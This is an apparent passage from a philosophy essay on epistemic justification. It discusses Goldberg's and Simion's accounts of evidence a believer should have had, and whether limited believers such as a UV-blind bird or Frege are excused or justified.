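Sanford Goldberg, among others, holds that evidence a person should have had can make their belief unjustified. He connects what people should have known with what others are entitled to expect of them. For example, patients are entitled to expect their doctor to have read an important safety warning about a drug. If she hasn't, her belief that the drug is safe may be unjustified on this view, even though everything she has read supports it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the UV-blind bird, because nobody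 is entitled to expect it to know about the mark.

Simion (2024), in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, offers a way to say that Carla already has the evidence. On Simion's view, a fact is evidence for a hypothesis if the believer is in a position to know the fact and it makes the hypothesis more probable given the rest of her evidence. She is in a position to know a fact if she has an ability whose function is to produce knowledge, and that ability can easily take in the fact in believers of her type. If there is a table right in front of her, that fact is evidence for her even if she isn't paying attention to it. The fact that there is a table in the next room isn't evidence for her if someone put it there without telling her.

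A fact can be unavailable to a believer for three reasons: believers of that type may be unable to take in that kind of information, there may be too much information to take in at once, or the fact may be in the wrong place. The third reason is why Simion thinks we should read the newspaper on the table in front of us but not a letter under the doormat. The missing mark is unavailable to the UV-blind bird for the first reason.

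Simion accepts a restricted version of "ought" implies "can". Lasting features of a type of believer limit what its members ought to take in, but biases and wishes don't. A man whose prejudice makes him unable to believe women still ought to believe them, because other people with the same type of mind can. This view probably implies that Dan and Carla are unreasonable and the bird isn't. The verdict on Colin depends on whether his type is human beings or colour-blind human beings. Simion says lasting physical limits are relevant, which suggests the second, but admits that it can be hard to say what type a believer belongs to.

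Another of Simion's examples looks like a case of the relativity of support. A car in the driveway is evidence for Simion that its owner is at home, but not for Simion's three-year-old son, Max, who can't process the connection. An essentialist could reply that Max doesn't know enough about how people use cars, so this may be another difference in background information.

*Epistemic Oughts of Attention* considers what this kind of view implies about attention. If people ought to believe whatever they have enough undefeated evidence for, and forming a belief about something involves at least some attention to it, then they sometimes ought to attend to things. Philosophers more often treat what people ought to attend to as a moral or practical matter. On either account, Carla could fairly be criticized for not attending to the buttons, but attention would not have helped the bird.

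### Excused or justified?

One could accept that the UV-blind bird has these limits and still argue that she has an excuse, but no justification, for believing that the egg is hers.

Some philosophers hold that only knowledge is fully justified belief, so the false beliefs of a brain in a vat, whose experiences are all misleading, can be blameless at best. Many people think the brain's beliefs are justified, but these philosophers reply that people tend to mistake blameless beliefs for justified ones. Simion reports that Jessica Brown has examined several accounts of blamelessness and argues that none of them supports this reply. Simion's own theory is also based on knowledge, but it allows that a brain recently put in a vat has justified beliefs, because it is using abilities that work properly.

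Applying the proposal to the bird raises a problem, because an excuse requires a failure to meet some standard. If the standard is to believe only what one knows, the UV-blind bird falls short when the egg is a cuckoo's. But a UV-sighted bird would also fall short if a cuckoo's egg had a perfect copy of the mark, so falling short doesn't depend on having limited senses. If the standard is to believe what fits one's evidence, the UV-blind bird meets it when foreign eggs are rare and she has grounds for thinking so, and she therefore doesn't need an excuse.

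The proposal also doesn't account for why the bird has good reason to believe that an egg is hers in the wood where foreign eggs are rare, but not in the wood where half the eggs are perfect copies. Her evidence can explain this difference, but her excuse can't, because she is equally unable to see the mark in both woods and so has the same excuse in both.

When Dan sobers up and realizes what he missed, he should stop believing that the coat is his. But if the UV-blind bird learned that eggs have marks she can't see, she should still be about 90% confident that this egg is hers, because nine in ten of the eggs that look like this to her are hers. She should become less confident if she learns that this particular egg has no mark, but that would be new evidence about the egg.

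The proposal is right about some believers. If half the eggs in a wood are perfect copies and a bird there can't help believing that an egg is hers, she has an excuse for her belief but no justification. The same is true of the patient with Capgras delusion. Dan may not even have an excuse if he chose to get drunk.

It is harder to decide about people who have the evidence but find it too difficult to work out what follows. Before Russell's letter, Frege already had all the information he needed to reject Axiom V, because his other beliefs implied that it was false. By Smithies's ideal standard, his belief in the axiom fell short, but the difficulty of the problem excused him. By Thorstad's standard, he may have needed no excuse, since he may have reasoned as well as anyone could expect of a mind like his.
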